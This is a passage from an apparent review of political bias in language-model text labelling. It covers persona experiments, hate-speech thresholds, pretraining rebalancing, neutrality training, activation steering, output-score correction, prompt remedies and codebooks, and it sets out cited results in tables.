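| Republicans | 51.2 / 40.6 | 45.1 / 51.4 | 55.5 / 68.0 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |

When given a persona, the two larger models flagged more of the attacks on that persona's side, as the opinion explanation predicts. The smallest model flagged more of everything with a left-wing persona, so the persona seems to have changed how strict the model was overall rather than which side it favored.

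Every post in this test was hateful, so the results show which attacks the models missed but not which harmless criticism they would have flagged. A left-wing persona might make a model better at recognising attacks on liberals, for instance by making left-wing associations more active, without making it more likely to flag legitimate criticism of them. Testing the models on harsh but legitimate criticism of each party would settle this.

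The same study's larger test, on hate speech against groups such as women and Muslims, did include harmless posts. Llama 3.1 70B caught 84% of the hateful posts with libertarian-left personas and 74% with authoritarian-right ones, but it also flagged more harmless posts with the libertarian-left personas. This suggests that those personas lowered the model's threshold for labeling a post hateful rather than helping it recognize hate speech better. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this change because it was nearly the same without a persona (78.0%) as with one (78.3% on average).

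The effect seems to depend on how political the content is. In an earlier experiment on hateful memes, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* found that political personas made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that hate speech detection may be too deeply embedded in a model's training for a prompt to change it much. The later results for attacks on liberals and conservatives suggest this does not hold when the targets are political.

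In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, using four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 3. They tested each model without a persona, with a centrist persona and with a persona from each corner of the political compass, varying the wording of the prompt 300 times for each condition. The test set had 13,320 posts about ten groups, half of them hateful and half harmless. Personas could move a large model's compass score by several points, but they had a modest effect on hate speech labels. Differences between personas accounted for a standard deviation of at most about 0.13 in the probability of hate.

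Personas hurt performance more in a second task, which asked whether a debate motion was positive or negative towards its subject. For example, a motion to require photo ID at polling stations is positive towards photo ID, whatever anyone thinks of the policy. Compared with no persona, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with left-wing personas, 11 with right-wing ones and 3 with centrist ones. Debevc and colleagues suggest that a strong political role pulls the model towards that role's views. The models may have judged whether the persona would like the subject instead of whether the motion was positive towards it.

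That test had only 30 motions, so a few difficult ones could change the averages. Even the larger models did poorly on some motions whose correct label seemed to conflict with the models' own views, including ones on voter ID and abstinence-only sex education. Opinion may explain those errors, but the models also did poorly on bribery, which does not divide left from right.

### From assigned personas to default leanings

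A persona experiment doesn't show that a model's ordinary leaning affects its labels when the prompt asks only for a label. A persona prompt tells the model to adopt a point of view, which may reasonably include judging posts as such a person would. The personas in the Reddit test were also far more extreme than most models' default answers.

By a rough estimate, the default opinions of Llama 3.1 70B could shift its labels on attacks against liberals by 3 or 4 points. The estimate draws on Gemma 3 12B, which scored −2.7 on the economic scale of the compass without a persona, −7.4 as a Marxist and 6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. Its default is 2.7 points from the centre, about a fifth of the 14.3 points between the two personas. Applying that ratio to Llama's gap of 18.6 points on attacks against liberals gives the 3 or 4 points. This assumes that labels move in proportion to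 compass scores and that the ratio is the same for both models. Nobody has tested either assumption, and a model's default opinions may have no effect on its labels.

Debevc and colleagues' results without a persona give more direct evidence. Each group in their test has equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, so a model with recall R and precision P flags a share R(1 − P)/P of the harmless posts. The table shows this share for Gemma 3 27B.

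| Group targeted | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LGBTQ people | 96% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Christians | 60% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Black people | 80% | 63% | 0.64 |
| White people | 69% | 52% | 0.64 |
| Muslims | 69% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Men | 68% | 38% | 0.70 |
| Women | 59% | 46% | 0.60 |

The AUC is almost the same for posts about LGBTQ people and posts about Christians, so the model separates hateful from harmless posts about equally well for both groups. Yet it flags far more posts about LGBTQ people, both hateful and harmless. Qwen 3 32B shows a similar difference. A lower threshold for a group that the left tends to defend explains this pattern, while familiarity does not. The smaller difference between posts about Black people and posts about white people also fits this explanation.

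Other groups do not fit this pattern. The figures for Muslims and white people are nearly identical, although a left-leaning model should be more protective of Muslims. The model also caught fewer hateful posts about women than about men, and its lower AUC for women suggests that it had more trouble telling hateful posts about them from harmless ones. Even the gap between LGBTQ people and Christians may have a simpler cause. Harmless posts about LGBTQ people may contain more words that are also used as slurs, which would raise their scores whatever the model's politics. Debevc and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model's position on the political compass predicts how well it detects hate against each group.

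The design of *Whose Side Are You On?* could provide a better test. The study gives models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and asks them first to identify each post's stance, then to state their own. If models misread the posts they oppose more often than the posts they support, their opinions would be a likely cause. The study measures which politicians' posts the models support, but it doesn't measure how accurately they identify the stances.

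### Reluctance and overcorrection

A model's threshold may also depend on how post-training taught it to handle sensitive subjects, regardless of party. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, proposes that models favour labels that seem socially acceptable. One model might be less likely to call a tweet offensive, while another might call too many tweets hateful because a milder label could seem permissive. Kotte tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

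| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen 2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen 2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

These differences are much larger than most of those between political personas. A researcher who compared Zephyr with Mistral on attacks against one party might easily mistake a difference in general strictness for a political one. Zephyr's hate speech results also show that errors can cancel out in a total. Of the tweets, 43% were hateful. Zephyr labelled 68.4% of those and 23.9% of the rest as hateful, which comes to 43% of all the tweets (0.43 × 68.4% + 0.57 × 23.9%), even though it missed almost a third of the hateful ones.

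On tweets about abortion, all three models used the label for no stance too often, which Kotte calls neutrality bias. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but Zephyr gave that label to only 27.9%, and Mistral and Qwen to 43.9%. Neutrality bias can look like bias against conservatives even if it affects both sides equally. If a model moved 40% of the tweets on each side to "no stance", the share opposed to abortion would fall by 27 percentage points and the share in favour (16.4%) by fewer than 7, because opponents wrote more of the tweets.

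The evidence that post-training causes these errors is limited. The three models differ in both pretraining and post-training, and Kotte acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. One result also counts against the explanation. If caution led Mistral and Qwen to label too many tweets hateful, a prompt that stressed safety and avoiding harm should have increased the share they labeled hateful. Instead, that share fell from 75.2% to 70.0% for Mistral and from 70.6% to 68.6% for Qwen.

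Newer models also vary in the labels they overuse. In *Read Between the Lines*, Lia, Dipta and colleagues (2025) had 28 models label 200 Bangla news articles as favouring the government, criticising it or neutral. People had labelled 33 of the articles favourable, 95 critical and 72 neutral. The published precision and recall imply that Claude Sonnet 4 labelled about 44 favourable and only 77 critical. Llama 3.3 70B also labelled about 44 favourable, but it labelled 112 critical and only 45 neutral, the opposite of neutrality bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within three articles of the human total in every category. The models' political opinions might explain some of these differences, but the study did not measure those opinions.

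Lia and colleagues also cite work by Prama and Islam in which most models rated left-leaning Bangladeshi news sources as more credible. These ratings could reflect political sympathy, the sources' reputation in the training text or real differences in reliability. Without an independent measure of reliability, a higher rating for one side is not evidence of an error.

### Comparisons with human coders

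People's political views can affect their labels too. For example, people react to party names, though less strongly than the models that Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested. A researcher deciding whether to use a model therefore needs to know whether its labels are more skewed than those of the coders it would replace.

Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, asked GPT-4, two political scientists and a group of paid online workers to guess the party of the US senators who wrote 500 tweets in the two months before the 2020 election. Half the tweets came from each party. GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual person and than the workers' combined answers. GPT-4, the experts and the workers all guessed "Democrat" too often. GPT-4's skew did not differ significantly from the experts', and the workers' skew was significantly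 larger.

This comparison is good evidence against the idea that a language model must be more partisan than people. It also suggests that GPT-4's skew need not come from its opinions. Some of the tweets, such as one mourning a friend, gave almost no clue to the author's party, and both people and the model may have defaulted to "Democrat". But the comparison includes only two experts, neither a specialist in American politics, and guessing an author's party is a different task from judging what a text supports.

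Other studies find that models label political text well. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, extended the comparison to politicians from 11 countries and again found GPT-4 more accurate. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, report that models locate policy positions in political texts better than experts do. High accuracy leaves less room for partisan error but does not rule it out.

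Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, in *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (2025), found that GPT-4 matched expert labels for up to 95% of tweets but did less well on longer news articles. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels gave almost the same results as those trained on the experts' labels. This is reassuring for researchers who trust the experts, but a model that reproduces expert labels will also reproduce any political lean in them.

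The reference labels for the Bangla articles could carry a political lean. Two people agreed on the labels for 73.5% of the articles, and a third person settled the rest, partly by considering the news outlet's political affiliation. These labels may therefore share some of the weakness of publisher ratings.

Errors that people and models share can make a worse model look better. If experts mistakenly label 20 of 100 conservative articles "left", a model that makes the same 20 mistakes scores 100%, while one that labels every article correctly scores 80%. Törnberg's test avoids this problem because a senator's party is public record, but no public record shows whether an article favours one side or a post is hateful.

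## Reducing the bias by changing the training data or the model

Developers can try to reduce political bias in labels before anyone writes a labelling prompt. They can change the pretraining text, repair the pretrained model, post-train it for neutrality, or adjust its activations and output scores as it runs. Changing the pretraining text could affect every later use of the model, but testing the change requires retraining the model.

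### Rebalancing the pretraining text

In a sample of 473,837 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining collection, Ceron and colleagues classified 18,196 as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. Deleting 7,936 left-leaning documents, only 1.7% of the sample, would make the two counts equal.

Left-leaning documents would probably still outnumber right-leaning ones after the deletion, because the classifier misses more of them. On 145 training documents that people had judged to be left- or right-leaning, it found 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. If those rates hold for the whole sample and the labels it assigns are correct, the sample contains about 22,500 left-leaning and 11,500 right-leaning documents. Counting the ones the classifier missed, the deletion would leave 1.26 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

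Equal totals would also leave topic-party associations in place. In the invented corpus from the first section, each side wrote 1,000 texts, but 800 of the 1,000 texts on climate came from the left. To break the link, a developer could give each text the weight

w = P(topic) × P(side) / P(topic, side).

Left-leaning climate texts then get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and right-leaning ones 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, so each group counts as 500 texts. The weighting would give the same 200 right-leaning climate texts more influence on the model, but it would add no new right-leaning arguments. It might also make the model worse at predicting an author's party.

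Ordinary quality filtering does not seem to remove the bias. Ceron and colleagues found that heavily curated collections leaned the same way as the less curated Pile and RefinedWeb on all eight policy issues. The strength of the lean differed consistently between the two groups on only two issues, foreign policy and free-market economics.

One objection to rebalancing is that it excludes legitimate views. Deleting left-leaning documents removes accurate reporting and ordinary advocacy, along with some of the language a model needs to recognise left-wing arguments. Adding right-leaning text avoids this, but developers also need to consider the type of text they add. Blogs and online forums supply much of the right-leaning material in Dolma, so matching only the number of documents could mean balancing newspaper articles with forum posts.

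There is also no agreed definition of a balanced corpus. A developer could include equal numbers of documents from each side, or match each party's share of the vote or public opinion on each issue, and a corpus balanced between American parties could be lopsided in Germany or India. Ceron and colleagues consider real neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion equal room would include defences of Nazism. Instead of recommending equal balance, they ask developers to document what their corpora contain. They also call for research on how political stances relate to factual accuracy, because a corpus balanced between true and false claims would teach a model errors.

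Nobody appears to have measured how politically rebalancing a pretraining corpus affects the labels a model assigns. Ceron and colleagues leave even the effect on a model's opinions to future research. Feng and colleagues trained each model on text from one political side, then combined the finished classifiers in a partisan ensemble rather than combining the corpora. The closest evidence comes from older research on gender and migration.

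### Whether an early repair survives

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, rebalanced training text and then checked the errors of systems built on it. They worked with word2vec and a similar method, fastText. To measure bias in the vectors, they used a test that compares a word w with two lists of words, A and B:

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b),

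where a and b run over the words in A and B, and the cosine is higher for vectors that point in similar directions. In their gender tests, the lists contained male and female words, and w was a word about careers, science, family or art. A political version could compare "emissions" and "burglary" with the names of Democrats and Republicans.

The researchers raised or lowered this bias either by removing sentences that fitted or contradicted a stereotype, up to 5% of the training text, or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained systems to detect hate speech in English and Spanish and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in English. They compared the systems' precision and recall between groups.

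Across hundreds of models, bias in the vectors did not reliably predict bias in the systems' errors. The clearest link was in the pronoun task, but only with word2vec. In English hate speech detection, changing the finished vectors moved the recall gap in the expected direction, while rebalancing the text tended to move it the other way. The choice of algorithm could also reverse a gap. With the same unmodified tweets, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, and 4 points lower with word2vec.

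Part of the problem was the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks themselves. It found moderate to high correlations for the pronoun task but little or no correlation for hate speech. A measure of topic-party association might therefore need to use the topics and names in the articles a researcher plans to label. Even then, it might not predict the errors.

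Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested ways to reduce bias in RoBERTa, the model Feng and colleagues used. They fine-tuned it to identify occupations in about 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. For biographies, they measured bias by comparing recall for people described as "she" and "he". For comments, they measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people.

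The researchers then changed the model or its fine-tuning data and compared the resulting pattern of bias across occupations or groups with the ordinary model's. Even if the two patterns had a correlation near 1, the size of the bias could differ.

| Change | Task | Correlation with the original pattern |
|---|---|---:|
| Remove gender associations from the model's word vectors | Occupations | 0.96 |
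| Balance "he" and "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data | Occupations | 0.94 |
| Skip pretraining | Occupations | 0.93 |
| Skip pretraining | Toxicity | 0.64 |
| Remove every mention of the groups from the fine-tuning data | Toxicity | 0.93 |
| Skip pretraining and remove every mention | Toxicity | 0.09 |

Repairing the model before fine-tuning barely changed its errors. However strong the repair, the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even a model with no pretraining learned much the same bias from the biographies it was trained on. Steed and colleagues estimated that a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of recall for "she" to recall for "he". Repairing the model's associations had an effect less than a tenth as large, and in the wrong direction.

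The last two rows of the table show that pretraining still matters. When the fine-tuning data did not mention the groups, the pretrained model kept its bias, but the model without pretraining did not. The pretrained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, which Steed and colleagues suspect it had learned from insults on the web. A pretrained model can evidently still use associations from pretraining when its labelled examples do not cover a subject.

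This suggests that developers of a fine-tuned political classifier should examine the labelled examples first. A balanced pretraining corpus would not correct for publisher ratings in those examples. Good examples can help. Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o-mini's sentiment effect for Trump close to that of AllSides' experts. But on subjects the examples do not cover, a classifier may still use associations it had before fine-tuning.

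Some bias corrections may survive later fine-tuning better than others. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method that first trains a model to avoid bias on one task, then fine-tunes it on another without further correction. The paper reports that this reduced bias on tasks that included hate speech and toxicity detection. Training a model to classify without bias may change more of the model than removing a direction from its word vectors does.

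Correcting bias early should have more effect on zero-shot classification, which skips fine-tuning. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models 3,160 sentences containing a pronoun and two occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much the pronoun's gender affected whether the model chose that occupation, first from the probabilities of possible continuations and then from answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher. Biases in base models and their instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher.

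These correlations give little information about the size of the bias. The table shows the average bias for Llama 3 8B, where zero means the pronoun's gender made no difference.

| Sentences | Continuation probabilities | Zero-shot prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only one occupation fits the pronoun | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| Either occupation fits | 46.0% | 48.7% |

With the prompt, the model made better use of the sentence when it settled the answer, but relied on the stereotype about as much as before when it did not. A prompt may have the same effect on political labelling, with the model still relying on topic when the text does not settle the label. However, Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim a causal link, and they did not repair a model's pretraining and then prompt it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that a model's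 score on a test of its associations can change while its behaviour stays the same.

### Post-training for neutrality

Developers have put more effort into neutral answers than into neutral labels, partly under political pressure. In July 2025, a US executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's November announcement of its neutrality work to the campaign against "woke" AI.

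OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. The remaining bias appeared mostly with emotionally charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts produced more of it than conservative ones. It often appeared as personal opinions, one-sided framing or heated language, which a one-word label cannot contain. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* states that the evaluation covers ChatGPT's written responses.

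Anthropic compares a model's responses to requests from opposing political perspectives. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then that the law weakens it. A model counts as even-handed if it puts the same effort into both. Anthropic automated this test in November 2025 but conceded that political bias has no agreed definition, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the graders disagreed, with GPT-5 sometimes accepting a pair as even-handed although one response sounded helpful without doing what the user asked.

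These evaluations measure bias but do not show which training reduces it. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describe a training method and compare the same model before and after. They took Qwen3-14B and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts rewarded substantive help with political requests. For the other half, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then rated the model's answer from 1 (like the left-leaning one) to 5 (like the right-leaning one). The reward for these prompts was

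reward = balance × helpfulness,

where balance is highest at a rating of 3. Because the two are multiplied, an evasive answer earns little even if it favours neither side.

The table shows the results. GPT-5.5 was the judge for the first two columns. Sentiment consistency measures whether a model uses a similar tone and framing for paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. The last column comes from a separate public set of paired requests.

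| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The gains are large, but "helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name. The judge scores each response separately, and the measure is the average of those scores. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, and so does a model that partially helps both. The even-handedness test compares the two sides directly, so it is better evidence of equal treatment.

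The definition of balance also depends on Gemini's two answers. Suppose the left-leaning answer is mild, at −2 on a scale from −5 to 5, and the right-leaning one is strong, at 4. The training then rewards answers around 1, which is right of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit any such asymmetry. They audited answers from several models before choosing Gemini's, but have not tested answers written by people.

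None of these evaluations tests labels on political text, so it is unknown whether a model trained to write evenly about Christianity and Islam would also apply the same threshold for hate speech against Christians and Muslims. Persona experiments by Debevc and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since large shifts in a model's expressed opinions changed its hate speech labels only modestly. Training a model to be cautious could even make labels worse if the model then overused "neutral" or "no stance", the error Kotte found in labels for tweets about abortion.

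Developers could apply consistency training directly to labels. Phan and colleagues cite a working paper by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas in which language models called hypothetical incidents terrorism more readily when the attacker was Muslim or right-wing than when he or she was Christian or left-wing. A developer could write pairs of incidents that differ only in the attacker's politics and reward a model for giving both the same label. The developer could do the same with sentences that differ only in a party's name. This method would not require defining a political midpoint, because the two labels only have to match.

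### Steering a model's activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the output of each attention head for 1,280 texts from each political side and trained a probe on each head to distinguish liberal from conservative texts. The best probe was right 90% of the time. They then selected the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total.

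For each selected head, they calculated the average output for each political side, μ₁ and μ₀, and the direction from one to the other,

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

They added ασv to the head's output while the model answered the political compass test. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v, and α sets the strength of the intervention. With α = 25, the model's position moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the English prompt. Directions calculated from English text also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

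Steering a model by 25 standard deviations can make many of its responses unusable. In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers raised the average number of unusable responses to the 62 statements from 0.6 to 32.8. In Romanian, steering towards conservative answers raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. In English, the average was at most 1.4. A correction that seems safe in English could therefore make a model useless for labelling in another language.

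In the study, researchers shifted a model's opinions but did not try to centre them or measure any labels. Zhang did measure labels in a steering experiment, and the same leftward steering had opposite effects on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Anyone using steering to reduce bias would have to choose its direction and strength separately for each model, by checking labelled text from both political sides.

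### Correcting the output scores

A less invasive method lets the model process the text normally and adjusts only its final scores for "left", "centre" and "right". In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) tested this on MITweet, a collection of tweets labelled by political leaning on twelve subjects, such as migration and military force. Without examples, Qwen 2.5 7B labelled almost everything "left", including "Stronger border control is the only way to restore order." Yet its internal vectors for left, centre and right tweets lay roughly in that order along one direction. Xia and colleagues concluded that the model had much of the information it needed but converted it poorly into labels.

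Their method takes the model's internal vector h for a tweet and calculates two numbers,

s = v_s · h + b_s and g = ln(1 + exp(v_g · h + b_g)).

The first, s, moves the scores between left and right. The second, g, is never negative and moves them towards the centre. If the model's original scores are z_L, z_C and z_R, the corrected ones are

- left: z_L − s − g/2
- centre: z_C + μg
- right: z_R + μs − g/2

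where μ, between 0 and 1, limits how much the centre and right scores change. Exponentiating the three scores and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities. The table shows an invented example with original scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, and μ = 0.8.

| Correction | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| s = 1.5, g = 0 | 17% | 28% | 56% |
| s = 0, g = 2 | 16% | 80% | 4% |

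Training sets v_s, v_g, b_s, b_g and μ to make the correct labels more probable, using 20% of MITweet's labelled examples for each subject. The language model itself does not change.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, zero-shot | 44.9% | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, corrected | 65.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 47.0% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, corrected | 66.8% | 0.51 |
| BERTweet, fine-tuned | 62.5% | 0.42 |

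The zero-shot models saw no labelled examples, so the fairer comparison is with BERTweet, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on MITweet. The correction beats it by about 3 to 4 points of accuracy. The method trains about 8,200 numbers for Llama 3 8B, because v_s and v_g are each as long as h, although Xia and colleagues describe it as training only a handful. That is enough to act as a small classifier. They do not compare the method with an ordinary probe trained on the same examples, or with simply subtracting a constant from every "left" score, which might fix much of the problem.

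Performance is still poor on some subjects, such as personal rights, where Llama's macro-F1 rose from 0.07 to only 0.37. Xia and colleagues describe gains of 20 to 30 points on the five subjects where the model did worst, but the gains on two of them were 18 and 11 points.

The correction could also learn to rely on a tweet's topic, because the vector h contains information about the tweet's subject as well as its argument. If most of the training tweets on military force have the label "right", the correction can raise its accuracy by moving every tweet on that subject to the right. It would then mislabel left-wing tweets on military force.

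### Fitting a model to each annotator

Xia and colleagues present their method as a way to match a particular annotator's political judgement, though they tested it only on MITweet's own labels. They argue that people with different politics read the same text differently, so a single model cannot represent them all.

Such a correction would remove some errors. No careful annotator would label nearly every tweet "left", so almost any annotator's labels would improve on Qwen's. Beyond that, the correction replaces the model's bias with the annotator's, because the training measures only agreement with the annotator's labels. Suppose one person labels 60 of 100 ambiguous tweets "left" and another labels 30 of them "left". If one model matched the first person's labels perfectly and another matched the second's, each would score 100%, but the models would disagree on at least 30 tweets.

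This is useful for a news site that wants to show how conservative and liberal readers would each rate an article. It does not help a researcher who wants to know which party the article supports, unless the researcher has a reason to trust one annotator over the other. The researcher could check by fitting a correction to each annotator and testing both on pairs of articles that argue opposite sides of the same topic. A correction that had learned only its annotator's political leaning would shift both articles in a pair the same way and separate them no better than the original model did.

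## Reducing the bias by changing the prompt, the input or the analysis

Most researchers who label text with a commercial model have no access to its training data or activations, so they can't retrain or steer it. They can still reword the prompt, edit the text they submit, or correct their results afterwards. The Media Bias Detector's developers, for instance, rely on comparisons between outlets' coverage of the same event. These remedies are simple to apply, but their effects are easy to misread because a measure of bias can improve while the labels get worse.

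### Two indices of bias

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, asked GPT-3.5 to label news articles from two collections as left, right, centre or uncertain. FlipBias contains 1,022 sets of three articles on the same event, one each from the left, centre and right. ABP is the collection of more than 30,000 articles from *We Can Detect Your Bias*. In FlipBias, the model labelled 60.5% of left-leaning articles "centre". It mislabelled right-leaning articles this way less often, and in both collections it recognised right-leaning articles better than left-leaning ones.

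The researchers interpret this as a sign of left-leaning views. To a reader on the left, a left-leaning article may seem ordinary, so he or she calls it centrist. They measure the tendency with two indices:

BTI-1 = (share of left articles labelled centre) − (share of right articles labelled centre)

BTI-2 = (share of centre articles labelled right) − (share of centre articles labelled left)

On both, a positive score is supposed to indicate left-leaning views. GPT-3.5 scored 0.06 and 0.01 on FlipBias.

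Lin and colleagues say they assume the errors come from a political viewpoint rather than a lack of ability, but the indices cannot test this. A model that knew right-wing language better would also miss more left-leaning articles and get a positive BTI-1.

The team also had GPT-3.5 continue articles from their opening words and checked which side's articles the continuations resembled. With openings of 20 to 160 tokens, 53–55% of the continuations were closer to the left's articles, but with 320 tokens only 41% were. With a different similarity model, the split was almost even for the shortest openings and reached 58% left at 320 tokens. The evidence for a left-leaning viewpoint is therefore weak.

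The direction of the errors also changed with the topic. In FlipBias, BTI-1 was 0.31 for articles on Barack Obama's policies and 0.29 for criticism of an immigration programme, but −0.27 for the Trump administration's response to sanctions on Russia and −0.58 for media coverage of that administration. In ABP, scores were likewise positive for some topics (security and terrorism) and negative for others (Trump's government and the trade war with China). Some of this variation is noise. If a topic has 70 articles divided evenly among the three labels, chance alone can produce a BTI-1 of up to about 0.28 in either direction. The score of −0.58 is about twice as far from zero, so at least some of the reversals are probably real.

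### Why a lower index need not mean better labels

A model can score zero on both indices without labelling a single left or right article correctly. If it labels everything "centre", BTI-1 is 1 − 1 = 0 and BTI-2 is 0 − 0 = 0. The table shows four invented models tested on equal numbers of left, centre and right articles.

| Invented model | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Correct labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels every article correctly | 0 | 0 | 100% |
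| Labels every article "centre" | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Labels left articles "right" and right articles "left" | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Finds 70% of left and 80% of right articles, labels the rest "centre" | 0.10 | 0 | 83% |

The last model is far more useful than the two above it, but it is the only one with a score that suggests bias.

Lin and colleagues tried several remedies on FlipBias. They added one of three things to the prompt: Wikipedia definitions of left, right and centre, example headlines, or a sentence asking for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 labelled articles. Judging by the published figures, they seem to define recall as the share of left- and right-leaning articles that the model labels either left or right, even if it picks the wrong side. Accuracy likewise measures only whether the model distinguishes slanted articles from the rest.

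| Version of GPT-3.5 | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original prompt | 0.06 | 0.01 | 15.4% | 42.3% |
| Definitions added | 0.03 | 0.00 | 9.4% | 38.8% |
| Six example headlines added | 0.04 | 0.00 | 9.7% | 39.3% |
| Request to be unbiased added | 0.01 | 0.00 | 6.7% | 37.4% |
| Fine-tuned on left articles only | 0.00 | −1.00 | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned on left, centre and right equally | 0.00 | −0.68 | 89.9% | 65.8% |

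The request to be unbiased was the best of the prompts by BTI-1, cutting it from 0.06 to 0.01. But the model then answered "centre" or "uncertain" for more than 93% of the slanted articles. This brought it closer to the invented model that labels everything "centre", so someone using it to compare newspapers would have less information than before.

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The version trained only on left-leaning articles labelled every centre article "left". Even after training on equal numbers from each group, the model labelled about 75% of centre articles left and 7% right, judging by its precision, recall and BTI-2. Its accuracy rose to 65.8%, but a program that called every article slanted would score 66.7%, because two thirds of the articles are slanted. The model trained only on left-leaning articles has the most negative BTI-2 in the table, probably because it learned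 to answer "left", so a negative BTI-2 doesn't necessarily indicate right-leaning views.

Newer models still label too many articles "centre", including all the commercial models tested in *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026). The study gave nine models 12,000 articles from ABP, split equally between the three labels, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 48.0% correctly and GPT-5 47.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, but they did not test this. ABP's labels rarely differ from the publisher's rating, so some of the errors may be neutral reports that the models reasonably labelled "centre".

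### Exact label definitions

Another possible remedy is to tell the model exactly what "left" means. Political scientists do this for human coders with a codebook, a set of written definitions with rules for doubtful cases. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether language models follow one. They rewrote three existing codebooks so that every label had a one-sentence definition, notes on what it includes and excludes, and, where possible, examples. For news about American protests, the new format raised average F1 from 0.48 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.51 to 0.65 for Mistral 7B. For sentences from party manifestos, which had 142 labels, neither model exceeded 0.21 with either format.

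The researchers then shuffled the label names in a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, so that "riot" might come with the definition of an assassination. A model that followed the definitions would adjust its answers, but both models did worse. They also did worse when the names were uninformative, such as "label 1", so they were evidently relying on what the names usually mean. Mistral also labelled a statement in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that label. Further training on labelled examples helped much more than rewriting did, raising Mistral's F1 on the Pakistani data from 0.53 to 0.82.

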